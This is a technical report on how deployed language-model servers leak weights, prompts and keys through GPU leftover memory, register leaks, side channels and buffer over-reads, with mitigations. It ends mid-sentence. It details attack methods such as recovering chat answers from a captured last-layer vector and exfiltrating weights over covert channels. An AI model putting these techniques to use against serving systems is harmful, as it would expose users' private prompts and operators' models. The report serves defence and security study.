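# Leakage of model weights, hyperparameters and user data through memory disclosure in deployed AI systems

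## What a running model keeps in memory, and who could read it

Memory disclosure happens when data in a computer's working memory reaches a person or program with no right to it. The problem is much older than AI, but it is more serious in a deployed AI system (one that answers requests from real users) because the same memory holds an expensive model and whatever its users have just typed.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. Architecture hyperparameters specify how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how many attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) each layer contains. Training hyperparameters, such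 as the learning rate, batch size and optimizer, control how the model is trained. A server needs the weights and architecture hyperparameters to generate every token. It does not need the training hyperparameters and normally does not load them, so anyone who wants them has to infer them.

Developers guard weights mainly because they are expensive to produce. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He added that guarding weights also matters for security, because someone who knows a model's architecture and weights can mount much stronger attacks on it, including attacks that recover facts about its training data. Users risk exposing private information, since a prompt may contain a medical history or a draft contract, and the person who typed it cannot know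 where the server stores it.

### One prompt through a retrieval-based chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents. Before the first question arrives, the server reads the model's weight file from disk into the main memory of the host, the computer that contains the GPU, and copies the weights from there into the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's *Memory Management*, the reference for this part of NVIDIA's programming interface, recommends a special kind of host memory as a staging area for such transfers, so parts of the model can also be in host memory, at least for a while. The configuration stays in the host's heap, the region of main memory from which a program takes space as it runs. It typically includes the architecture hyperparameters, file paths, and the passwords or access keys that the server uses to reach other services.

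When an employee asks a question, the text arrives over the network and the server stores it as readable text in a buffer on the heap. A second, smaller model turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The company has already prepared an embedding for every passage of its documents and keeps the passages and their embeddings in a retrieval database. The database software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and the server adds these passages to the prompt. The prompt therefore contains the employee's words, the company's standing instructions and extracts from documents that the employee may never see in full. The retrieved passages end up in the model server's heap whether the database runs on the same machine or another one.

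The server then converts the text to tokens and sends them to the GPU. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses again for every later token. To avoid recomputing them each time, the server stores them in the KV cache, usually in the GPU's main memory. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of people using the system at once. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) point out in *PAGE404* that the cache can outgrow the GPU's memory, and that developers then either limit the length of conversations or move data between the GPU and the host. Moving the data also places values computed from users' prompts in host memory.

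After the last layer, the model has a score for each possible next token. The server picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. The answer builds up as text in the heap, next to the prompt, until the server sends it.

### The memory inside a GPU

A GPU consists of many compute units, each with many simple processors that run threads in parallel. A program that runs on a GPU is called a GPU kernel, and it often performs a single step of the model's computation, such as one matrix multiplication. Kernels can use several kinds of memory. The scope and lifetime entries below follow the *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* from NVIDIA (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs). The local-memory sizes come from *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), and the cache and global-memory sizes come from *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald,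 2024).

| Memory | Who can use it | Lifetime | Typical size | Contents during inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers (on the chip) | One thread | The thread | 4 bytes each, many thousands per compute unit | Numbers in the middle of a calculation |
| Local memory (on the chip) | One block of threads on one compute unit | The block | 16–64 KB per compute unit | Pieces of weight matrices and of layer inputs |
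| Caches (on the chip) | Managed by hardware | Until newer data replace the old | 256 KB (first level) and 50 MB (second level) on an NVIDIA H100 | Copies of recently used global memory |
| Global memory (separate chips) | All threads, and the host | Until the program frees it | 80 GB on an H100 | All weights, the KV cache, inputs and outputs of layers |

This report uses "local memory" as most of the industry does, to mean what NVIDIA calls "shared memory." NVIDIA uses "local memory" to mean an overflow area that is private to each thread, located off the chip, and as slow as global memory.

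Local memory matters for security because programmers put valuable data there for speed. To multiply two matrices, a kernel can fetch each number from global memory every time it needs it, or it can copy a small square tile of each matrix into local memory once and reuse it. On its V100 card, NVIDIA measured an effective bandwidth of 119.9 GB/s without local memory, 144.4 GB/s with tiles of one matrix in local memory, and 195.5 GB/s with tiles of both. In a language model, one matrix holds weights and the other holds values computed from the user's prompt. Any well-optimized kernel will thus leave samples of both in local memory when it finishes, and the next kernel to run on that compute unit may belong to someone else.

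On phones and many laptops, the GPU has no separate global memory and uses part of the host's main memory.

### Why GPUs separate programs less strictly than CPUs

On a CPU, the operating system gives each process, or running program, its own virtual address space. The processor translates every address the program uses into a physical location, using tables that only the operating system may change. A process therefore has no address that leads to another's memory, which is called process isolation. Isolation alone is not enough, because the operating system assigns the same physical memory to different programs over time. *Memory initialization*, a page of documentation for the QNX operating system, explains that sensitive data in memory a program has released can be exposed in a later allocation. Operating systems usually prevent this by filling memory with zeros before another program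 receives it. According to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), the system need not erase memory as soon as a program frees it, as long as a process that reads memory it has never written finds only zeros.

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) reports that once a program copies data to an NVIDIA card, the operating system no longer controls access to it, and NVIDIA's driver is solely responsible for protecting it. Many outside experts review an operating system's isolation code, but hardly anyone could review the driver because NVIDIA kept its source closed. NVIDIA also did not document whether memory was zeroed after release. The researchers suspected but had not confirmed that manufacturers had sacrificed security for speed, since clearing memory after every kernel takes time.

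In one experiment on global memory, a process filled four 64 KB arrays on the GPU and ended. A second process then requested four arrays of the same size, wrote nothing to them and copied two back to the host. Those two contained exactly what the first process had written. When the second process requested a different amount of memory, it recovered only part of the data. The researchers also attacked a publicly available program that performs encryption on the GPU, and obtained the secret text or pieces of the key in 30% of attempts on one card and 12% on another. The cards and drivers dated from 2013 or earlier.

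Much of this stems from the history of GPUs. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that GPUs began as graphics devices, for which security flaws rarely had serious consequences, and that vendors changed the hardware and programming models quickly, with little documentation. Some designs also lacked virtual memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that, without it, the addresses of different processes lead to the same physical memory, and data remain there after a program has ended. Wang and Oswald add that GPUs expose performance counters (hardware tallies of events such as memory accesses) more openly than CPUs do, which helps an attacker observe a neighbour.

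Vendors have fixed some of these weaknesses. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes use one GPU at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, on cards older than the Volta generation, a kernel that read outside its allotted range could access another process's memory without causing an error. From Volta onwards, each process has a fully isolated address space. Wang and Oswald still describe MPS as lacking this isolation, which is more accurate for older cards than for current ones. For stronger separation, NVIDIA offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a card in hardware. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) describes how each instance gets its own share of global memory, compute units and second-level cache. Only certain data-centre and high-end workstation cards support MIG.

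NVIDIA's current reference for the standard function that allocates GPU memory still states, "The memory is not cleared." A program may find only its own old values there, and the driver may well erase memory between processes, so the statement does not establish that one customer's data reach the next. But no documentation promises this erasure, and developers would be unwise to rely on it.

### Leftover data, buffer over-reads and side channels

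Failures of isolation give an attacker three different things to work with, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Leftover data are values that one program wrote to registers or memory and that nobody cleared before another program could read them. The second program breaks no boundary in the ordinary sense, because it is allowed to use the memory, although it has no right to the data left there. The fault is the failure to erase that data, as in the experiment with the four arrays.

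A buffer over-read is a bug in which a program reads past the end of a buffer. Typically, the program uses a length stated in a request or a file without checking it against the space actually available. Process isolation gives little protection, because the bytes beyond the buffer usually belong to the same process. A model server keeps all its users' prompts in one heap, so it can copy one user's text into another user's response while reading only memory that the operating system allows it to read. Checking the length prevents the over-read, while erasing memory after use only limits the damage.

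In both cases, the attacker receives actual bytes from memory. They may be incomplete or hard to interpret, but a leaked buffer can contain part of the actual prompt.

A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emission, that depends on secret data. The attacker measures the signal and must infer the secret from it. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, stress that such attacks need no software bug. These attacks exploit how correct programs behave on real hardware, which also makes them hard to remove. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) proposes a design for running several jobs on one GPU that gives each job its own virtual address space. This provides basic memory safety, but the paper lists side channels as an open problem.

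Nazaraliyev and colleagues used timing to infer details of another user's language model and prompt on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU closely enough for the GPU to use host memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each region of host memory, and after 256 accesses, by default, the driver moves the data into GPU memory. All users of the GPU share one driver and one pool of counters, even when MIG separates everything else. An attacker in one MIG instance can repeatedly trigger these moves and time them. The moves take longer when a program in another instance calls on the driver, for example to launch a kernel. From the pattern of delays, the researchers could tell different language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of the victim's prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average, but they did not recover any of its text.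 NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but does not regard it as a security issue, partly because the leakage is coarse. That is a fair description of the leakage about the prompt, but an operator who bought MIG for strict separation may still consider it a security issue.

Some attacks combine routes. Mohammadi and colleagues classify the traces left when a GPU switches between users as side channels, including both delays and residual register contents. Under the definitions used here, the delays are a side channel and the register contents are leftover data. The distinction matters in practice because erasing the registers removes the contents but not the delays.

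Three other ways of losing a model or its data are separate from memory disclosure. An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers, which does not require reading any memory. A model can also memorize passages of its training data and reproduce them in its output. Because those passages are encoded in the weights, this would happen even on a perfectly isolated machine. A thief with a stolen password can also download a complete copy of the weight file from storage, a risk addressed by ordinary file security. Public discussion often conflates these problems. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, introduce the dangers of model theft with the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. They note that this is unconfirmed, and the suspicion is not evidence of a leak from memory.

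### Four positions for an attacker

How serious a leak is depends heavily on where the attacker has to stand.

A remote client can only send requests over the network and observe the replies and how long they take. This is the weakest position and the most widely available, since any customer has it. The client can't read GPU memory directly, so it depends on a bug in the server software, such as the buffer over-read in Ollama (a program for running language models on one's own hardware), or on differences in response time that depend on other people's data.

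A co-tenant is another user or program on the same physical machine or GPU. It needs no administrator rights. To exploit LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed leftover data in the local memory of several vendors' GPUs, an attacker only had to be able to run ordinary GPU programs. It is less clear how many systems have co-tenants. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought it unlikely that large cloud providers let customers share a GPU without dividing it physically, but said they lacked conclusive evidence because the providers publish so little about how they share GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume that sharing is common on machines as expensive as the GH200. Shared university servers and phones with several apps also have co-tenants. Renting out whole GPUs prevents side-channel attacks that require using the GPU at the same time as the victim, but customers may still use the same card one after another,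 and data can leak if nobody erases the memory in between.

The machine operator controls the operating system, the driver and the hypervisor, which is software that divides a machine into virtual ones. The operator may be a cloud company's administrator or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. Wang and Oswald describe such an attacker as the standard assumption behind Intel's SGX, a hardware feature that shields sensitive programs even from the machine's own operating system. On an ordinary server, the operator can read a model's memory without exploiting a flaw, because the operator controls the software that enforces isolation. Confidential computing is designed for this case and uses hardware to isolate a workload from the operator.

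A person with physical access to a device can connect probes to its power lines or hold an antenna near the chip. Mohammadi and colleagues point to smart cameras, drones and sensors, whose owners or thieves can do this. Wang and Oswald expect GPUs to give off clearer signals than CPUs because they draw more power. In a data centre, physical access is largely limited to staff, so a laboratory result is weak evidence of the danger to a model that runs only in data centres.

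Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish only between physical and remote access, and they count attackers in a shared cloud as remote. This distinction is too coarse for assessing the security of a deployed model because a co-tenant and a remote client have very different powers. A provider can also exclude co-tenants by assigning hardware differently, but it cannot exclude its customers.

### What fits into a leak

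To give a sense of scale, this example uses a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is small by current standards but realistic for a single GPU. The server stores each weight, and each number in the KV cache, in 2 bytes. For every token, the cache holds a key and a value in each layer, which is why the second row includes a factor of 2.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
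|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
| KV cache for one token | 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | about 0.5 MB |
| KV cache for 4,000 tokens | 4,000 × 0.5 MB | about 2 GB |
| One embedding | 1,536 numbers × 4 bytes | about 6 KB |
| A prompt of 500 words | 500 × 6 characters | about 3 KB |
| An access key | some tens of characters | under 100 bytes |

A token's KV cache entry takes up more than 100,000 times as much space as the token's text. Many newer models shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values. If four heads share one set, the entry shrinks to about 130 KB, which is still far larger than the text.

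A single 64 KB memory leak could contain about twenty prompts, ten embeddings, or an eighth of the KV cache for one token. To collect all the model's weights, an attacker would need about 214,000 non-overlapping leaks of this size, and would then have to work out which bytes belong to which matrix. Anyone could read a leaked prompt without such reconstruction.

Besides spying on neighbouring MIG instances, Nazaraliyev and colleagues built a covert channel, in which a program inside one instance deliberately sends data to a cooperating program in another. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, even with a cooperating program inside the victim's system, 14 GB would take about five months to send, while the 500-word prompt would take about three seconds.

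LeftoverLocals gives a real example of the imbalance. The AMD card that Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, a little over 5 MB in all. The weight matrix of the victim model's last layer took up 128 MB, far too much to fit. The vector that the model multiplied by that matrix was computed from the user's conversation and took up only 4 KB, so an attacker could capture all of it.

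Small leaks therefore endanger prompts, retrieved passages and access keys long before they endanger weights. This does not apply to a machine operator, who can copy 14 GB as easily as 14 KB. A leak of only a few megabytes of weights can also reveal which model is running, because those weights can serve as a fingerprint that identifies a known model. If the model is public, the attacker can then download the rest. An attacker also may not want an exact copy. Rakin considers complete recovery of a large language model's weights through side channels too ambitious, perhaps impossible, but argues that coarser facts, such as which weights are zero or how many bits the server uses for each weight, could help someone train an imitation that behaves much the same.

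## Leftover data in GPU registers and local memory

A GPU register or cell of local memory holds its last value until a program overwrites it or the power goes off. When a kernel starts, the GPU reserves the registers and local memory that the kernel's code requires. When the kernel ends, the GPU only marks that space as free, and the next kernel on the same compute unit may receive the same physical cells. Unless the hardware, the driver or one of the kernels overwrites those cells in between, the second kernel can recover the first one's data by reading the cells before writing to them.

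GPU programming standards treat such a read as a programming error with an undefined result. Sorensen and Khlaaf point out that GPUs neither check for it nor log it, so a victim has almost no way of noticing. GPUs also tend to run one kernel to completion before starting another, even when the two belong to different users. This avoids the overhead of interrupting a kernel halfway, but it regularly leaves one user's data in memory that another user is about to receive.

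### Early findings on NVIDIA cards

Di Pietro and colleagues tested local memory in 2013 on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 and a GeForce GT 640. One process ran a kernel that filled local memory with numbers in increasing order, repeating it 50 times. A second process, taking turns with the first, ran a kernel that copied local memory out. It recovered every value in the original order, because the cards assigned blocks of threads to compute units in a fixed sequence, so the attacker's blocks ran on the same units as the victim's. NVIDIA's software cleared local memory before the victim's process exited, so the attacker had to read it while the victim's program was still running. Clearing memory at exit therefore gives little protection to a chatbot server, which may run for weeks.

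The same researchers also found a leak through registers. When a kernel needs more registers than the chip has, the compiler places the excess in global memory, which is called register spilling. On the GeForce card, some of this memory was still allocated to another process, and the attacker could read that process's data, but not change it, while it was in use. When the attacker requested 32 KB of registers and the victim held 32 MB of memory, two attempts recovered 64 KB of the victim's data, and the amount grew steadily with further attempts.

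NVIDIA appears to have tightened its clearing since then. Sorensen and Khlaaf found only zeros in the local memory of a GeForce RTX 4070, and suggest that the earlier research may be the reason. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes an attack that gains control over an NVIDIA GPU's memory, provides indirect evidence that global memory is now cleared too. To locate a victim's data, the attacker filled about 47 GB of GPU memory, let the victim run, and then found about 100 pages that contained only zeros. The most likely explanation is that the driver now clears pages when they pass from one process to another, but the researchers were looking for encryption keys, not testing for this.

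### LeftoverLocals

In September 2023, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The flaw became public on 16 January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969 (CVE numbers identify known flaws). CERT/CC lists GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected.

The test uses two small programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly launches a kernel that fills all of local memory with a recognizable value, such as 123. The listener repeatedly launches a kernel that writes nothing to local memory and copies whatever it finds there to global memory, where an ordinary program can search it. If the listener reliably finds 123, data are leaking from one process to another. The listener needs fewer than ten lines of GPU code, and Sorensen and Khlaaf think amateur programmers could carry out this part of the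 attack.

They ran the test on hardware from seven vendors. Their text gives the number of devices as 11, although the tables list 14.

| Vendor | Devices tested | Result | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Leak | A17 and M3 chips fixed; the iPad apparently patched; the MacBook still leaking |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Leak | Still affected; AMD was considering mitigations |
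| Qualcomm | Two phones (Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2) | Leak | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Arm | Three devices with Mali GPUs | Values other than zero, but not the writer's | Arm reviewed the values and denied a leak |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros | Google found other Imagination GPUs affected; fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros | NVIDIA stated that its devices were not affected |
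| Intel | One small desktop computer | Only zeros | No reply |

The attacker has to share a GPU with the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak between users of a shared Linux server, between programs on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers, which package programs separately but let them share a machine. The attack was harder on phones because background apps could not normally use the GPU. The malicious app had to run side by side with the victim or come to the foreground quickly after it. In Sorensen and Khlaaf's tests, a web page could not carry out the attack because WebGPU, the browser interface that gives pages access to local memory, initializes that memory first.

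The amount that leaks depends on the size of the GPU. On the RX 7900 XT, a listener can copy all of the local memory, about 5.5 MB, in one run. The victim in the main experiment was a language model with 7 billion weights and 33 layers. A listener that runs once after every layer collects 33 × 5.5 MB, or about 181 MB, which is the figure Sorensen and Khlaaf give for each query. That figure is better read as a ceiling for one pass through the model, which produces one token. A long answer takes many passes and so offers many more chances to copy data, but the listener will not always run at the right moment.

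### Recomputing an answer from one stolen vector

In the experiment, the victim chatted with WizardLM-7B, an open-weight model, using llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. The attacker wanted to read the model's answers, but local memory never holds them as text.

The attacker first had to identify the model that was running. In most layers the GPU multiplies two matrices, and local memory holds tiles of both, so each capture contained about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of values computed from the conversation. Over 33 layers this adds up to about 80 MB of weights, which is far less than the whole model but enough for a fingerprint that the attacker can compare with the weight files of public models. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this comparison would be straightforward and did not measure how often it succeeds. The assumption is reasonable for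 unrelated models, because long runs of identical weights are very unlikely to occur by chance. Two versions of the same model may share most of their weights, so they could be harder to tell apart.

Once the attacker has downloaded the model, only the last layer matters. It takes a vector *h*, which summarizes the conversation so far, and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary:

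*z* = *W* *h*

Each entry of *z* is the score of one possible next token. The matrix is the same for every user and, for an open model, public. The vector depends on the conversation and is private. An attacker who has both can do the multiplication on another computer, look up the token with the highest score and repeat this for every token of the answer. (A server that chooses at random among the likely tokens may pick a different one, but the attacker still sees the same scores.)

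The attack therefore depends on *h* fitting into local memory. At a width of 4,096, with 4 bytes per value, the vector is 16 KB, a quarter of the 64 KB on one compute unit. Sorensen and Khlaaf give its size as 4 KB, which would be only one byte per value. They may have counted values instead of bytes, but the vector fits either way. The matrix, which they put at 128 MB, is about 23 times as large as all the local memory on the card.

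The way GPUs multiply a matrix by a vector also helps the attacker. Every row of *W* is multiplied by the whole of *h*, so a fast kernel copies *h* into local memory once and reuses it for each row. The attacker then needs to find *h* among everything else the listener collects. In this setup, *h* appeared as a 4 KB block of numbers with zeros on either side, and nearly every such block came from the last layer. A different model or GPU would probably need a new search pattern.

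The version of llama.cpp that Sorensen and Khlaaf used kept partial sums in local memory during this step rather than *h* itself, and they replaced that part of the program with their own, more conventional kernel. They state that a more complicated calculation would also work against the original, but did not demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that the hardware leaks and that a common way of writing the kernel exposes conversations, but not that every llama.cpp user with an affected card was exposed to this attack.

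The recovered text was readable but contained errors. If the listener ran twice before the model produced another token, a word appeared twice, and if it ran too late, a word was missing. Sometimes the attacker mistook other data for the last layer and obtained a nonsense token. Slightly damaged vectors produced wrong words with related meanings. In the published example, "Facebook" replaced another name in a text that also mentioned Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the match as highly accurate but give no error rate.

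### If the model is not public

If the model is private, the attacker can still capture *h* but lacks the *W* needed for the last multiplication. Without *W*, *h* is a list of 4,096 numbers with no obvious meaning. Waiting longer is unlikely to expose *W*, because the last layer uses each weight only once per token, so a kernel gains little by copying the weights into local memory. The attacker would learn the model's width from the length of the vector, and perhaps the length of the answer from the number of vectors.

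This protection is incomplete because many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, meaning that a company has trained a public model a little further on its own data. If the extra training left the last layer unchanged, the public matrix works perfectly, and if it changed the layer slightly, the public matrix may still produce much of the text. An attacker who can also use the service as a customer could send prompts, capture the resulting vectors, and collect examples of *h* together with the answers they produced. If the service revealed the score of every token, 4,096 linearly independent vectors would be enough to solve for *W* exactly. Few services reveal that much, so the attacker would probably have to train a program to guess tokens from vectors. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not try either approach.

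They argue that open models are particularly exposed, and they criticize the claim that openness alone makes AI safe, since an open model still runs on GPU software that outsiders cannot inspect. They are right that open models are more exposed to this attack. But a company that runs a secret model on the same hardware leaks the same vectors, and its users are relying on the attacker not knowing the weights, which may not last.

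### Whispering Pixels

Registers, which hold the values a GPU is computing with, can leak leftover data just as local memory can. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) showed that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm did not clear registers before giving them to a new kernel. They tested a MacBook Air with an M1 chip, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm Adreno GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070. On the Apple and Qualcomm chips, all register contents could leak, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA card, only values that the victim had just written to memory leaked, and only for 16 of every 32 threads.

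As with LeftoverLocals, the attacker is a co-tenant without special rights, but this attack is harder to carry out. Compilers give a variable a starting value if the programmer forgets to, so a kernel written in an ordinary GPU language never reads a stale register. Pustelnik and colleagues therefore had to alter the compiled machine code. They also had to run their kernel on the same core (their term for a compute unit) as the victim's, immediately after it. The GPU offers no way to choose a core, so they launched enough work to occupy all of them.

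Register remapping caused more trouble. Programs identify registers by number, but the GPU decides which physical register each number refers to. The researchers found no pattern in these assignments on Apple's chips, so two neighbouring values in the victim's kernel could end up far apart in the attacker's. Qualcomm's assignments were so regular that an attacker could read the victim's register 44 by reading register 44. On the Apple and NVIDIA chips, the attacker could rely on the order of the data only within groups of 32 threads and had to work out how the groups fitted together. On the Qualcomm chip, longer stretches stayed in order.

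To test the leak on image recognition, the researchers attacked a small four-layer network that processes 28 × 28 pixel images. They targeted the output of the first layer, which consists of filtered copies of the input that still look like the original picture. Each copy has 576 values. On the Qualcomm chip, the attacker could capture 256 of these values (44.4%) in the correct order from a single run of the network, and parts of the image were clearly visible. On the NVIDIA card, the data arrived in 16-pixel strips that overlapped by 8 pixels, and the researchers reassembled the image by matching the overlaps.

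They then attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the NVIDIA card. This attack targets the model's first step, whereas LeftoverLocals targets the last layer. GPT-2 replaces each token with a fixed vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are only about 51 million possible sums, and anyone with the public model can calculate them in advance. The researchers built a lookup table and searched the leaked data for 16 consecutive values that belonged to one of these vectors. A match identifies both the token and its position, so the attacker can put the words in order even if they leaked out of order.

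Pustelnik and colleagues report that this reconstruction was 100% accurate, with no false or missing tokens. It took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer, or about four hours for a 650-token prompt, but the attacker can do this work later on another machine. A language model feeds each token it generates back in as input, so the same step also exposes the answer.

The researchers expect the attack to extend to the largest models, since all of them begin by turning tokens into vectors. They did not test this, and there are two reasons for caution. The attacker needs the model's table of token vectors, so a private model has the same limited protection as before. Many later models, including Meta's Llama family, also do not add a position vector at this step, so the attacker has only one vector per token to search but loses the information that put the words in order.

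Pustelnik and colleagues also used stale registers as a covert channel, which carried 413 megabits per second on the Apple chip, 241 on the NVIDIA card and 19 on the Qualcomm chip. At the NVIDIA rate, 14 GB of weights would take about eight minutes to send. The channel requires a cooperating program that can already read the weights. Without one, an attacker gets only what the victim's kernels leave behind. Blocking a compromised model server's network access may therefore not stop the weights from leaking if strangers share the GPU.

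### Zenbleed and the host's registers

Registers in the host's CPU can also leak data. *Zenbleed*, by Google researcher Tavis Ormandy, describes a flaw he found in AMD's Zen 2 processors that exposed the contents of their registers. Modern CPUs have wide vector registers, which they use for calculations and for everyday jobs such as copying text and measuring its length. These registers are labels for slots in a common pool, the register file, which all programs on the same physical core share.

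When a program clears the upper half of a vector register, the processor sets a flag that means "treat this as zero" instead of writing zeros, and frees the slot for reuse. The processor sometimes does this speculatively, based on a guess about which instructions come next. If the guess was wrong, it undoes the clearing by removing the flag. But another program may have received the slot in the meantime, and its data then appear in the first program's register. Ormandy could trigger this deliberately and read about 30 kb per core per second, even across virtual machine boundaries.

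*CVE-2023-20593*, the public announcement of 24 July (Ormandy, 2023), lists AMD's EPYC 7002 server processors and several Ryzen series as affected. Ormandy did not attack an AI system, but a model server on such a machine would pass users' prompts through these registers whenever it copies text or measures its length. The attacker would only need to run a program on the same core. AMD has released a fix to the processor's microcode, its internal low-level instructions. Machines that cannot install the fix can use a setting that avoids the flaw but may slow the processor down.

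### Who clears the memory, and at what cost

The cleanest solution is for the GPU or its driver to erase registers and local memory after each kernel, before anyone else's kernel can start. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that the Mesa driver, open-source graphics software for Linux, already wiped local memory on AMD cards, but it used a separate kernel to do this, so a listener kernel could be scheduled between the victim's kernel and the wipe.

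AMD has since taken a different approach. Its advisory on LeftoverLocals, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new mode that stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* prescribes the same mode for CVE-2024-21969, the register leak on its GPUs. Pustelnik and colleagues had not reported testing AMD hardware, so this advisory brings the number of affected vendors to four. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the mode runs a small program called a cleaner shader between jobs to erase both registers and local memory. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reports that the GPU's firmware triggers this program. That should close the gap in Mesa's method, because other users' jobs have to wait.

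The mode is off by default, so even a fully updated AMD card can still leak unless an administrator has switched it on. AMD expects a slowdown that grows with the number of processes that would otherwise have run in parallel, plus a smaller one from the clearing itself, but gives no figures. The slowdown therefore mainly affects operators who share a GPU among several users, who are also the ones who need the protection. For someone who runs a single program on a card, the mode has little effect on speed or security. For cases in between, an administrator can leave the mode off and run the cleaner shader by hand, for example whenever a user logs out.

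AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, starting with data-centre products. Windows users of the Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the original experiment, did not get it until June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public. Drivers for some embedded processors followed in January 2026. AMD last revised its register advisory on 23 February 2026.

Information about other products is less complete. Google planned to include protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in the January 2024 versions of ChromeOS. As of that month, Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm had all reproduced the register leak and told Pustelnik and colleagues that they were working on fixes. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed its firmware package as vulnerable, with the fix deferred, for every release from 14.04 to 24.10. The maintainers noted that they were unsure whether AMD's fix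 would arrive through that package at all, so the entry is of little use for determining whether a particular machine is safe.

Developers who cannot wait for a vendor's fix can make each kernel overwrite its local memory before it ends. Di Pietro and colleagues found that this added 0.27 and 1.66 milliseconds per kernel on their two cards, regardless of how much memory they overwrote, and judged the delay negligible. It may not be negligible for a language model. With at least one kernel for each of 33 layers, even 0.27 milliseconds per kernel would add about 9 milliseconds to every token. Those cards are long obsolete, and the delay could be much shorter on current hardware, but a developer would have to measure it.

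An optimizing compiler may also remove the instructions that zero memory at the end of a kernel, because the kernel never reads the zeros and so they do not affect its result. Di Pietro and colleagues avoided this in their measurements by overwriting memory with a value from the input instead of zero. Sorensen and Khlaaf recommend declaring the memory "volatile", which tells the compiler to keep every read and write. They warn that it is hard to check whether the zeroing instructions were kept, because systems often do not store the compiled GPU program and there are few tools to analyse it. Most developers also use kernels from optimized libraries, which they would struggle to change.

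For registers, self-cleaning works only on the Apple and Qualcomm chips. It fails on NVIDIA's, presumably because the kernel cannot reach the leaked value, which is a copy on its way to memory. Pustelnik and colleagues propose that the operating system inspect every GPU program before it runs and reject any that reads a register it has not written. This would stop their attack without the victim's help, but each type of GPU would need its own fast, reliable inspection tool. They consider the simplest remedy to be clearing registers in firmware, which only the vendor can do.

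These measures do not affect the copy of the prompt in the host's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined a server that ran the model Qwen3.5-9B partly on a GPU. The researchers put unique markers into the prompts and searched snapshots of the host's memory for them. They found nine markers immediately after a request and all sixteen after two more requests, so old prompts accumulated in memory while the server ran. After the server stopped, they found none in the regions they examined. In another test, they could still recover prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants. Clearing memory while the server was running reduced the exposure substantially but did not eliminate it.

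Taking such a snapshot normally requires administrator rights or access to the server's own account, so an ordinary co-tenant could not repeat the experiment. A remote client could still get the same leftover data if a bug made the server send out part of its memory.

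## Buffer over-reads in model-serving software

A remote client can obtain data through a buffer over-read only if the server copies the out-of-bounds data into something the client can retrieve, such as a reply or a file.

Model files are a likely source of buffer over-reads because each file records the size of its own contents. The file stores weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. A header at the start lists each tensor's name, shape (the length of each dimension), number type and the position where its data begin. Multiplying the lengths gives the number of values, so a 1,000 × 1,000 tensor should contain 1,000,000 values.

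Suppose the header declares 1,000,000 values of 2 bytes each, but the file contains only 1,000. The server loads those 2,000 bytes into a buffer on its heap and starts a loop that converts 1,000,000 values to another format. After the first 1,000, the loop reads past the end of the buffer and converts the next 1,998,000 bytes of memory as though they were weights.

One comparison prevents this. If *s* is the position where the tensor's data begin, *n* the declared number of values, *b* the number of bytes per value and *F* the length of the file, the server should continue only if

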